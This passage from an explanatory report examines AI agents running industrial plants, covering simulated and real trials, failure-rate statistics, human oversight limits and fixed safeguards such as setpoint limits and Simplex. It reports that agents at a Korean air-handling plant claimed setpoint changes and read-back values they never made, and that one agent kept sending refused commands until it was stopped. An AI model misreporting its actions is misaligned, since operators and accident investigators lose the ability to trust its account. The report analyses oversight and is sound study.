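In the next study from the same laboratory, with partners in Hamburg, Vyas and colleagues applied the supervisor pattern to two simulated processes. The agents switched valves and pumps on or off to complete a sequence in a four-tank mixing unit. In a stirred reactor under three PID loops, the agents changed the targets for temperature, liquid level and feed. The researchers injected one fault at a time and ran each model ten times per fault. A simulation tested every action the agents proposed before it took effect.

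| Process | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Failed pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
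| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the mixing unit, the paper reports totals of 60 out of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 out of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, but five faults at ten runs each make only 50 runs. The paper does not explain the difference, but the totals most likely include the ten runs of each model without a fault. Adding ten successes to each model's fault results gives exactly the published totals. On faults alone, the scores would be 50 out of 50 and 41 out of 50.

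GPT-4o-mini failed on the degraded pump because 71 of the 184 pumps and valves it activated were unnecessary, though it activated every one the plan required. In a real plant, that many unneeded activations could cause a nuisance or an accident, depending on the pipework. With the faulty sensor, the planning agent wrongly sent liquid through a bypass when the normal route was still usable, and the agent responsible for the valves carried out that plan without error.

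The reactor study counted a run as failed when the simulation rejected too many proposals and a fixed fallback policy took over, even if the reactor kept operating. GPT-4o-mini's six failures with the stuck cooling valve were mostly of this type. In these runs, the model couldn't find an acceptable proposal, but the plant may have been safe.

With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs but needed about two revisions per run, so the simulation rejected roughly 20 of its proposals along the way. The score of 10 out of 10 therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and the simulation. GPT-4o-mini received the same kind of feedback on the same fault, but the feedback did not lead to success in any run.

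A separate monitoring program identified the fault for the agents with both models, and a database described the equipment, the permitted states and the limits. When a real fault occurs, control room operators often spend most of their time finding out what is wrong. With GPT-4.1-mini, the whole procedure took an average of 33 seconds on the mixing unit and 52 on the reactor, although each call for an action took only about 2 seconds. Most of the remaining time went on looking up plant data, running simulations and repeating steps, so a faster language model would not shorten the procedure much.

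Later in the year, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a larger plant, in which a reactor and distillation column turn isopropanol into about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The plant had eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks. Agents could change setpoints within fixed ranges, alter the feed rate and start spare pumps, but had no control over the interlocks. The test had 20 scenarios, some with two or three faults at once. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

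Agents whose proposals were checked in some way reduced the stops to between five and eight when they ran on GPT-5 nano or either of two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the researchers' assumed prices, that recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. In four scenarios where the column's condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have saved the run, so no agent limited to one such action could have avoided all of the remaining loss.

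This is a substantial improvement over doing nothing, but doing nothing is a weak baseline. In four of the campaign's ten fault types, a pump tripped and had a working spare beside it. Any operator would start the spare, and many plants have a fixed rule that starts it automatically. A comparison with operators, or with a dozen such rules, would show much more clearly what the language model adds. The simulated plant was also paused while the agents decided, as the twin of the heaters had been, and the simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, including its current state, which no real plant has.

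A reviewing agent may share the planner's blind spots, and in one experiment, having a model review its own proposals brought no visible benefit. With Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when proposals were checked only for format and permitted range. It stopped in seven with fixed checks, and in 15 when a second call to the same model judged the proposal. The difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, and any harm from the second call may have come from rejecting good proposals rather than approving bad ones.

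### How much can 60 successes out of 60 prove?

A perfect score is compatible with a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For 60 runs and a failure rate of 1%, that is 55%, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. At 10% it is 0.2%, so a perfect score would be very surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

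*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*. GPT-4.1-mini had no failures in 60 runs on the mixing unit, so its upper bound is 3/60, or 5%. Ten of those runs probably contained no fault, and leaving them out raises the bound to 6%. The published result is therefore consistent with an agent that mishandles one fault in 20.

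Even that is optimistic, because ten repeats of one simulated fault resemble each other much more than ten different faults would. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was perfect on three of the mixing unit's faults and failed about half the time on the other two, so the type of fault mattered far more than luck. If the type of fault alone decided the outcome, the study would amount to five trials instead of 50, and the upper bound would be 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.) A realistic upper bound lies between the earlier one and 45%.

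To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 33 seconds each, these would take a little over a day of computing, which a university could easily manage. It is much harder to make the runs differ in the ways real faults differ, and to build a simulation that behaves like the plant when something is badly wrong.

A bound also applies only to the agent that was tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the count restarts at zero unless someone can show that the new model behaves the same way in the cases that matter.

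### A larger model on a real plant

The models discussed so far were all small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 nano is the smallest of its family. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) used much stronger models on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air, which factories use for products that moisture would spoil. It consists of commercial equipment controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it daily.

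The researchers mostly used GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, and ran some tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. One task was to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. The other was to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint, and the researchers did not tell it which. A fixed program checked every command, and the agent had to work out which setpoint it could change from the commands the program refused.

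The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The other two started with the chamber warmer than usual after daytime experiments, so the target may have been out of reach.

These results came from real equipment, and the heater trial produced nothing comparable. The tasks were easy, though. In one night's pair of dew-point runs, both agents succeeded by raising the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, and one of them later lowered it to 5.5%. An operator could have made the same changes in a minute. Eight successes out of eight also leave an upper bound of about 31% on the failure rate. And because the chamber's temperature takes about three hours to complete two-thirds of its response to a change, an agent could think for a minute before acting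 without endangering the plant.

The checking program refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of these were for setpoints that were off limits in that run, most often the chilled-water temperature. The agents could learn the limits only by trying commands, and the plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so these refusals are less alarming than they may seem. Nine other commands would have exceeded the total change allowed. In one run the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached that limit, and the researchers' software stopped the run after five refusals in a row. An agent that knew the plant well tried whatever it knew to be relevant to the goal. This is sensible behaviour in an engineer, but it is also a reason to restrict what an agent's commands can change.

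More worryingly, in at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and it attributed the difference to the plant.

Joo and Kim also had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the evidence available at the time. Depending on the run, 24 to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims were unsupported, compared with 4 to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took fresh readings at every turn. One of the two judges was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, but the other was an Anthropic model, and their scores for the runs agreed closely. GPT-5.6 Sol's more frequent checks of the plant probably explain much of the difference between the agents.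 When the researchers put current readings into GLM-5.2's prompt and asked again whenever it answered without using a tool, its share of unsupported claims fell from 47–59% to 31–38%, although those runs were also shorter.

An agent's account of an incident may differ from the actual sequence of events, so anyone investigating one at a plant that uses agents will need records from the equipment. A PID controller cannot fail this way because it produces no account of what it did.

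In a separate part of the study, Joo and Kim tested how agents use information about the plant. They turned the plant's records into nine tasks, such as explaining an odd reading or diagnosing a past incident, and gave them to four open models of different sizes. Adding a written description of the plant to the prompt raised the share of trials in which a model avoided the most tempting mistake from about 60% to 80%. The smallest model gained as much in overall score as the largest. But when the lessons of past incidents were in an operating journal that the models had to search, they called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never used it. These results suggest that many agents would not have searched the maintenance log in the earlier example, where an agent found an old note about a blocked strainer.

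Stronger models also do better at writing control programs. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) tested agents on five programming tasks, including an interlock for a pressure vessel and a tank that has to fill and heat. The agents had to test their own work without seeing the official test's error messages. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 8. One failure in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%. But the agent's work ends before the program runs, so engineers can test the program like any other.

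Since the heater trial, agents have become able to steer a real, slow, well-bounded plant to a target, and better models make fewer unsupported claims. None of these trials put a frontier model in charge of a fast or hazardous process. The simulated chemical plants either paused while the agent decided or left the diagnosis to another program.

### Learning controllers already in service

The longest recorded runs are by controllers that contain no language model. Before the Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa tested reinforcement learning on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant in Japan owned by the materials company JSR. In March 2022, Yokogawa announced that the system had controlled the column for 35 days that January and February. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because PID and model-predictive control had not worked for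 this part of the process. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible.

After training on a simulator, the system worked through the plant's existing distributed control system and could move only the valves that engineers had connected to it. Operators had run the column by hand until then and could presumably do so again if the system failed. In March 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had adopted the system permanently after almost a year of use. Yokogawa reported that steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.

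In a second case, a system of neural networks began recommending settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres in 2016, and people carried them out. Two years later the company let the system act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and the networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety constraints.

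Google kept the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller energy savings. The system discards actions with low-confidence predictions. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own. If Google's system fails or an operator switches it off, the cooling returns to the ordinary fixed rules. Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over the first nine months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later experiments at two commercial sites.

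These figures all come from the companies that built or sold the systems, or from their staff, and they measure energy far more carefully than safety. Even if the 35 days at JSR passed without a dangerous malfunction, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one every 12 days or so. A full year without one would allow a rate as high as one every four months. The controllers may well be much safer than that, but the length of the runs alone cannot show it.

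However, the column controller's record helps predict its future performance in a way that an agent's record does not. The controller reads the same instruments every time, works towards the same goal and moves the same valves within the same limits. Its future decisions will therefore mostly resemble its past ones, and a year of operation is a fair sample of them, at least for conditions that occurred during that year. A controller that decides every five minutes makes more than 100,000 decisions in a year.

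A language-model agent that has restarted a reactor 100 times might next have to deal with a leaking pump, using tools in an order it has never tried. The restarts are some evidence that it understands the plant, but they are not a sample of the task it faces next. Engineers can look for the worst that the column's controller could do by simulating combinations of valve positions, with each valve at either end of its permitted range. They can't test an open-ended planner this way, because there is no list of all the action sequences it might choose.

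A narrow controller trained on a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and its output may be confident but wrong in conditions it has not seen. It can also find unexpected strategies. One of Google's operators was pleased to see the cooling system learn to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy. If the strategy had been harmful, the limits on the system's actions would have contained it. A narrow controller also does nothing about faults outside its task. If a pipe on JSR's column had begun to leak, somebody else would have had to notice. Companies hope language-model agents will handle such faults.

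### Has an agent hurt anyone or damaged a plant?

As of October 2026, no public report appears to attribute an injury or serious damage to an AI agent running an industrial process, whether the agent used a language model or reinforcement learning. This is mildly reassuring about the few learning controllers that have run for years. It is almost no evidence about the safety of language-model agents, because hardly any of them send commands to hazardous equipment. Even if ten plants had each run one for a year without an accident, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about three accidents per ten plant-years, and no chemical company would accept even a tiny fraction of that rate.

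The public record would also miss many cases. In the United States, plants have to notify the CSB within eight hours of an accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage. The notification covers the substance, the casualties and the estimated cost, but not what kind of software controlled the process. The CSB fully investigates only a small share of these accidents. If an agent ruined a batch, or an interlock stopped its mistake, the company would usually not have to tell the public.

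It is difficult even for a company to determine whether an AI agent caused an accident at its own plant. In the SANS survey described earlier, 26% of respondents did not know whether their AI could write to control systems, and they might not think to check after an accident. An investigator could find that a valve opened because a PLC received a wrong setpoint, and record that as the cause, without establishing that an agent had chosen the setpoint. The 25 refused commands and the invented setpoint changes at the Korean plant are public only because researchers kept independent logs and published them.

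## Can human operators catch an agent's mistakes in time?

"Human in the loop" can describe at least three arrangements. An operator may approve each command before the agent sends it, approve a whole plan and let the agent carry it out, or watch the agent work and step in if something looks wrong. The operator needs different knowledge and a different amount of time in each case.

### Approving a command, approving a plan, or watching

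Before approving a single command, such as cutting the reactor's feed by a fifth, the operator has to know the reactor's current state and how the command will change it. Someone who has made the same change many times might need less than a minute. But a restart with 20 steps takes 20 approvals, and an operator who sees one step at a time can miss how the steps combine. In the earlier example of the raised setpoint and feed rate, each change was within the rules, but together they exceeded the cooling jacket's capacity.

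An operator who approves the whole plan has a better chance of spotting that combination. But they have to consider every state the plant will pass through and what would happen if a step failed, which could take ten minutes or more for an unfamiliar fault. The approval also goes out of date as the plant changes, so a company could make it expire after a fixed time, or as soon as a key reading such as the cooling flow leaves a stated range.

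Monitoring doesn't slow the agent down, but it gives the operator the hardest job. The operator has to know what the agent is trying to do, notice that something is wrong, work out why and take over, all after the bad command has gone out. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a person can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because the computer decides faster and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A language-model agent may be slower than a person, but it can base a decision on dozens of log entries that the operator has not read.

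### The time budget

If an agent proposes a response to a fault and an operator has to approve it, everything must fit within the process safety time:

margin = process safety time − detection − agent's decision − operator's diagnosis and approval − time for the correction to take effect

*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) describes storage tanks that feed a plant. After a low-level alarm, the operators have more than 60 minutes to switch to another tank. The table compares these tanks with the small unstable reactor described earlier, which reaches its limit 138 seconds after a 1-degree deviation. The reactor's alarm sounds at 2 degrees. Once the deviation passes 4 degrees, 55 seconds before the limit, even a fully open cooling valve can't stop the rise. The times for the agent and the operator are assumptions, as is the time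 needed to switch tanks.

| | Storage tanks | Small reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | 60 min | 138 s |
| Detection | −1 min | −42 s |
| Agent's decision | −1 min | −30 s |
| Operator's diagnosis and approval | −10 min | −60 s |
| Time for the correction to take effect | −10 min | −55 s |
| Margin | 38 min | −49 s |

Human approval is feasible for the tanks but not for the reactor. The reactor needs automatic protection whether or not the plant uses AI, because even without the agent, an operator who needed 60 seconds to respond would be 19 seconds late.

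Engineers normally set a minimum time that operators must have to respond to an alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite 20 to 30 minutes as the shortest acceptable response time for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. They took the figure from the 2007 edition of an EEMUA guide. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), so anyone applying the figure should check it there. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults on a distillation column. They found that all three left far less time than this and concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety layer for any of them.

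Bridges, who runs a safety consultancy, uses a looser rule. Operators should usually be able to diagnose and correct the problem within half the process safety time. That half should be longer than 5 minutes if they work only from the control room, or 10 minutes if they have to go out into the plant. A process therefore needs a process safety time above 10 or 20 minutes, respectively, before an operator can count as protection. The tanks pass both rules. Half of 60 minutes is 30, and the operator still has 28 after the agent detects the alarm and makes its proposal. The T2 reactor, which exploded at least ten minutes after its cooling failed, would be borderline at best on Bridges' rule and would fail EEMUA's.

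Neither rule was written for reviewing an agent's proposals. A ready-made proposal might save the operator time, but Bainbridge noted that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves.

A long process safety time also doesn't help if nobody knows it has started. Akintoye and Harrow write that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding as a tank filled. An independent switch then failed to stop the flow, and the tank overflowed and exploded. If an agent's command causes the problem, the first alarm may likewise come long after the command.

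### How many mistakes would get through?

Operators miss things even when they have enough time. According to HSE's *Control systems*, the usual assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100.

Suppose an agent makes 30 proposals a day and 1 in 100 is unsafe, which is about 110 unsafe proposals a year. An operator who misses 1 in 10 of these would approve about 11 a year, and one who misses 1 in 100 would approve about one. The plant's other protective layers would have to deal with those. The real number could be higher, because HSE's figures describe someone responding to a sign of trouble, whereas an unsafe proposal may look like any other and come with reasons for accepting it.

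Companies have disagreed widely about how far to trust operators. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some gave no credit for an operator's response to an alarm, while others assumed that it cut the risk by a factor of up to 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes any alarm and response credited with cutting risk by more than a factor of 10 as a safety instrumented system.

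Bridges adds that if an operator's error starts an incident, a company can't rely on the same operator to correct it, because whatever caused the error, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, may still be present. By the same logic, an operator who approved an agent's bad plan should not count as a safeguard against it, though a colleague who had not seen the plan might.

He also recommends that each operator practise the response to each such alarm, typically once a year. That is harder with an agent, because its next mistake may be one nobody has rehearsed. A company could plant bad proposals to see whether operators catch them, preferably on a simulator, since Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

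### Approval requests on top of alarms

The operator who reviews the agent's proposals usually has to answer alarms as well. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console and rates more than two in that time as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. If reviewing a proposal also took ten minutes, an agent that made six proposals an hour would leave the operator no time to answer alarms.

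Many operators have had no spare capacity for additional monitoring. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports on 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met the target alarm rate, about a quarter had one to two alarms per ten minutes, and the remaining 40% or so presumably had more. These figures are two decades old, and alarm systems may have improved since.

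The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood for one operator. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in July 1994, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In the last ten minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to handle, according to the centre's account of the accident. If each alarm took ten minutes, that would be almost 23 hours of work per operator. Operators often cancelled alarms because they were a nuisance. A request to approve an agent's plan would have arrived among hundreds of alarms, when a wrong answer mattered most.

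### Why supervision weakens with use

Bainbridge mainly argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over from it. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

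Operators' attention fades much faster than their skill. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from an agent in an emergency gets no such preparation.

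Good control can also hide a fault. If an agent keeps compensating for a cooling jacket that is slowly fouling, the operator sees a normal temperature for weeks and then an emergency. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor their own controls for unusual movements.

People also tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them properly, which psychologists call automation bias. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. Operators come to over-rely on AI partly because it is usually right. An operator who has carefully checked 200 good proposals has found no mistakes. But not all operators over-rely on automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

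Unlike the controllers Bainbridge had in mind, a language-model agent can explain its decisions in ordinary language, and CISA suggests that operators ask it to. But the same model generates the explanation, which may not reflect how it chose the command. At the Korean air-handling plant, agents confidently reported setpoint changes they had never made.

An explanation can also be true and still mislead. Suppose an agent proposes switching to the spare pump "because the main strainer is blocked". The operator checks the strainer, finds it blocked and approves. The explanation doesn't mention that the spare pump also serves a second reactor, so the operator never considers the second reactor. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants. For now, fresh instrument readings and a list of the other equipment affected would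 probably help the operator more than a fluent explanation.

### A proposal for nuclear control rooms

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent more or less freedom depending on the operator's condition. The system, designed at Tsinghua University, is meant for nuclear control rooms where operators work through screens. It identifies what has gone wrong in the plant and matches each step of the written procedure to the right place on the screen. It then simulates an operator to estimate how long the steps will take a real one, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the operator is to make a mistake under current conditions.

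A "safety gate" combines these estimates into a single risk figure. When the risk is low, the agent may give minor help with finding the right screen. When it is high, the agent can only explain the risk and make suggestions, which the operator has to approve. The agent never operates the reactor on its own.

Despite these tight limits, the design has two weaknesses. The gate requires approval when it classifies the operator as overloaded, which is when the operator is least able to review anything. The limit on the agent also depends partly on another language model's estimate, which can take up to 150 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a planned shutdown, but a fast accident could be over before the estimate is ready.

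Testing so far is limited. Xiao and colleagues had graduate students work through a reactor shutdown on a full-scale simulator for 20 to 40 minutes each. They give the number of students first as three and later as six, but they report about three hours of data, which fits six better. They found that their simulated operator's timings closely matched the students', and that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires the students filled in. They did not compare students with and without the agent, or report how many unsafe suggestions the gate stopped. They leave trials with working control-room crews to future research.

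The students also used a paper card, circling each action before taking it and crossing it off afterwards. According to the paper, this eliminated skipped steps. An agent should have to outperform operators who use cheap aids like this card, not just operators with no help.

### The team with and without the agent

Supporters of agents can fairly object that much of this compares a supervised agent with an ideal operator, when it should compare the same team with and without the agent. Real operators get tired and overlook faults, and an agent that monitors every trend all night will catch some of them. A few minutes' warning before an alarm, as in Honeywell's refinery pilots, could also give operators enough time to act when they would otherwise have too little.

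Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of developing faults. With an agent, the share missed is:

share missed = *d* × *m*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *m*₂

Here *d* is the share of faults that the agent flags, *m*₁ is the share of flagged faults that the operator misses, and *m*₂ is the share of unflagged faults that the operator misses. If the agent flags 80% of faults and the operator misses 2% of those, the team does well unless the operator has come to depend on the agent, which raises *m*₂. An operator working alone misses 10% of faults, while the team misses 7.6% if *m*₂ is 30% and 11.6% if it is 50%. The team does worse than the operator alone once *m*₂ exceeds 42%.

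So the argument depends largely on how much less alert operators become when the agent is silent. A trial in an agent's first week would probably underestimate this, because the operators would still have their old habits. Testing crews after months of use, and including faults that the agent misses or gets wrong, would be more informative. The comparison also has to count any harm from the agent's own commands. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

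### Stopping an agent partway

An operator who distrusts the agent can turn it off, but the industrial process carries on from wherever the agent left it. Suppose the agent is switching a reactor from its main cooling pump to the spare. The pipework can take only one pump at a time, so the agent stops the main pump first. If the operator turns the agent off before it starts the spare, neither pump is running and the reactor has no cooling.

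In a safer design, the agent would request the switch as a single action, and a PLC would run the tested sequence, which either finishes or restarts the main pump. Longer plans need points where the process can safely pause, and the operator should be able to see which of these points comes next. The unstable reactor has no safe pause point unless another controller takes over immediately.

The takeover also has to be smooth. In the earlier PID example, the formula set the cooling valve to 58% open, with 4 points coming from the integral term. If an agent had been holding the valve at 70% when the PID controller took over, the valve would immediately close by 12 points while the vessel was still too hot. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. At the moment of the switch, the controller sets its integral term to whatever makes the formula match the valve's current position (here 16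 points instead of 4) and corrects from there. If the agent's 70% was a mistake, the PID controller starts from the wrong position and needs time to correct it.

Stopping an agent that only writes setpoints is easier, provided the last setpoint is safe to keep.

Bainbridge's advice on failures of automation also applies to AI agents. If shutting the plant down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. In some faster failures, operators can gain time with actions that they must practise often on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

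## Can fixed protective layers keep an agent's mistakes harmless?

In the previous section's example, an operator who missed one in ten unsafe proposals approved about 11 of them a year. Automatic layers have to stop those commands or limit the damage. Engineers build these layers from fixed logic that works without evaluating the agent's reasoning. For example, a rule that a tank must not overflow applies no matter who sends the command.

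### Limits on setpoints

The simplest safeguard is a few lines of PLC code that compare each new setpoint with stored limits. Control systems already do this for values that operators type in. SANS author Michael Hoffman recommends treating an agent's setpoints the same way and adding checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security. These checks would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

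Suppose the reactor vessel has an equipment limit of 90 °C and a normal range of 76 to 84 °C, and its setpoint can move by at most half a degree a minute. If an agent asks for 95 °C, the code rejects the request. If it asks for 86 °C, an operator gets a warning and has to approve the change. A move from 80 to 84 °C goes through but takes eight minutes, which gives the PID loop time to keep up.

Trimming a command can make later steps in a plan unsafe. If an agent plans to halve the feed and then switch pumps, but the code allows only a 10% cut, the pumps will switch while the vessel holds far more heat than the plan assumed. The code should therefore report the value it applied, and cancelling the remaining steps would probably be safer than continuing. The agents at the Korean air-handling plant reported setpoint changes they had never made, which suggests that an agent can't be relied on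 to notice that its command was trimmed.

Separate limits also miss dangerous combinations, such as the earlier setpoint of 84 °C with 10% extra feed, which produced about 145 kW of heat against a cooling capacity of 140. An engineer could lower the setpoint limit to 83.4 °C, which keeps the heat just under 140 kW even at the highest feed. Or the engineer could limit the heat itself:

100 × 2^((setpoint − 80) / 10) × (feed ÷ normal feed) ≤ 140 kW

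This rule permits 84 °C with up to 6% extra feed. The agent has more freedom than under the two separate limits, but it can use up the whole margin, so an error in the heat estimate matters more.

A speed cap does not prevent oscillation either. An agent could raise and lower the setpoint by 2 degrees every few minutes, in time with the loop's own swings, without breaking any of these limits. A cap on the number of changes per hour would help.

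### Trying the plan on a digital twin

A digital twin can simulate what a series of commands would do over the next hour, and fixed code can then check the outcome against the plant's interlocks and operating limits, as in the trials by Vyas and colleagues.

The result depends on how well the twin matches the plant. Suppose the twin's jacket removes up to 140 kW, but mineral scale has cut the real jacket's capacity to 120 kW. A plan that raises the heat to 132 kW passes the simulation but overheats the real vessel. Engineers can simulate each plan at several capacities, say from 110 to 140 kW, and accept it only if every run stays safe. This protects against scale, but it also rejects the 132 kW plan when the jacket is clean and the plan would be safe. Engineers can also compare the twin's recent forecasts with thermometer readings and stop accepting plans when the two diverge.

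After a protective layer rejects a bad plan, the agent still has to produce a good one. Du and Chan report that systems which keep sending a language model's plans back for correction frequently run out of time or attempts before they get a valid plan. The plant then needs a controller that can operate without one.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the Simplex architecture, a design for a fixed protective layer, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her doctorate under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

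In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. A verified check then tests whether the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program and sorts the list by hand.

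Commands to a physical process are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is right. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which normally runs the process, with a simple one. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover if a command went ahead, which is easier to determine. A decision module watches the state and hands control to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

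The small unstable vessel from earlier shows how early that handover must happen. Its temperature deviations grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 60 seconds, the hard limit is 10 degrees above the setpoint, and a fully open cooling valve can hold back a deviation of at most 4 degrees. Suppose the decision module checks the vessel every 10 seconds and the valve takes 20 seconds to open. In those 30 seconds a deviation grows by e^(30/60), or 1.65 times, so the handover must happen before the deviation exceeds 4 ÷ 1.65, or about 2.4 degrees. If the valve takes 60 seconds to open, the handover must happen by about 1.2 degrees. It must happen earlier still if the agent's last command could add heat, so the agent can use only about 1 or 2 of the 10 degrees between the setpoint and the hard limit.

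Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The second uses the much simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region that the older laws can handle.

Simplex does not require proof that the complex controller is safe, but Mehmood et al. (2021) point out that in the original design the simple backup controller and the decision module must both be trustworthy. In their version, the backup controller supplies a sequence of commands in advance, which the decision module stores. They claim that this keeps the system safe even if neither controller can be inspected, as long as the decision module is correct.

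The arrangement also assumes the plant itself is working. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer fits it. If a blocked strainer halves the cooling water in the small vessel, the valve can no longer hold back 4 degrees, and a handover at 2.4 degrees may come too late.

### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce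 a broader method, in which the main controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else that nobody can fully verify.

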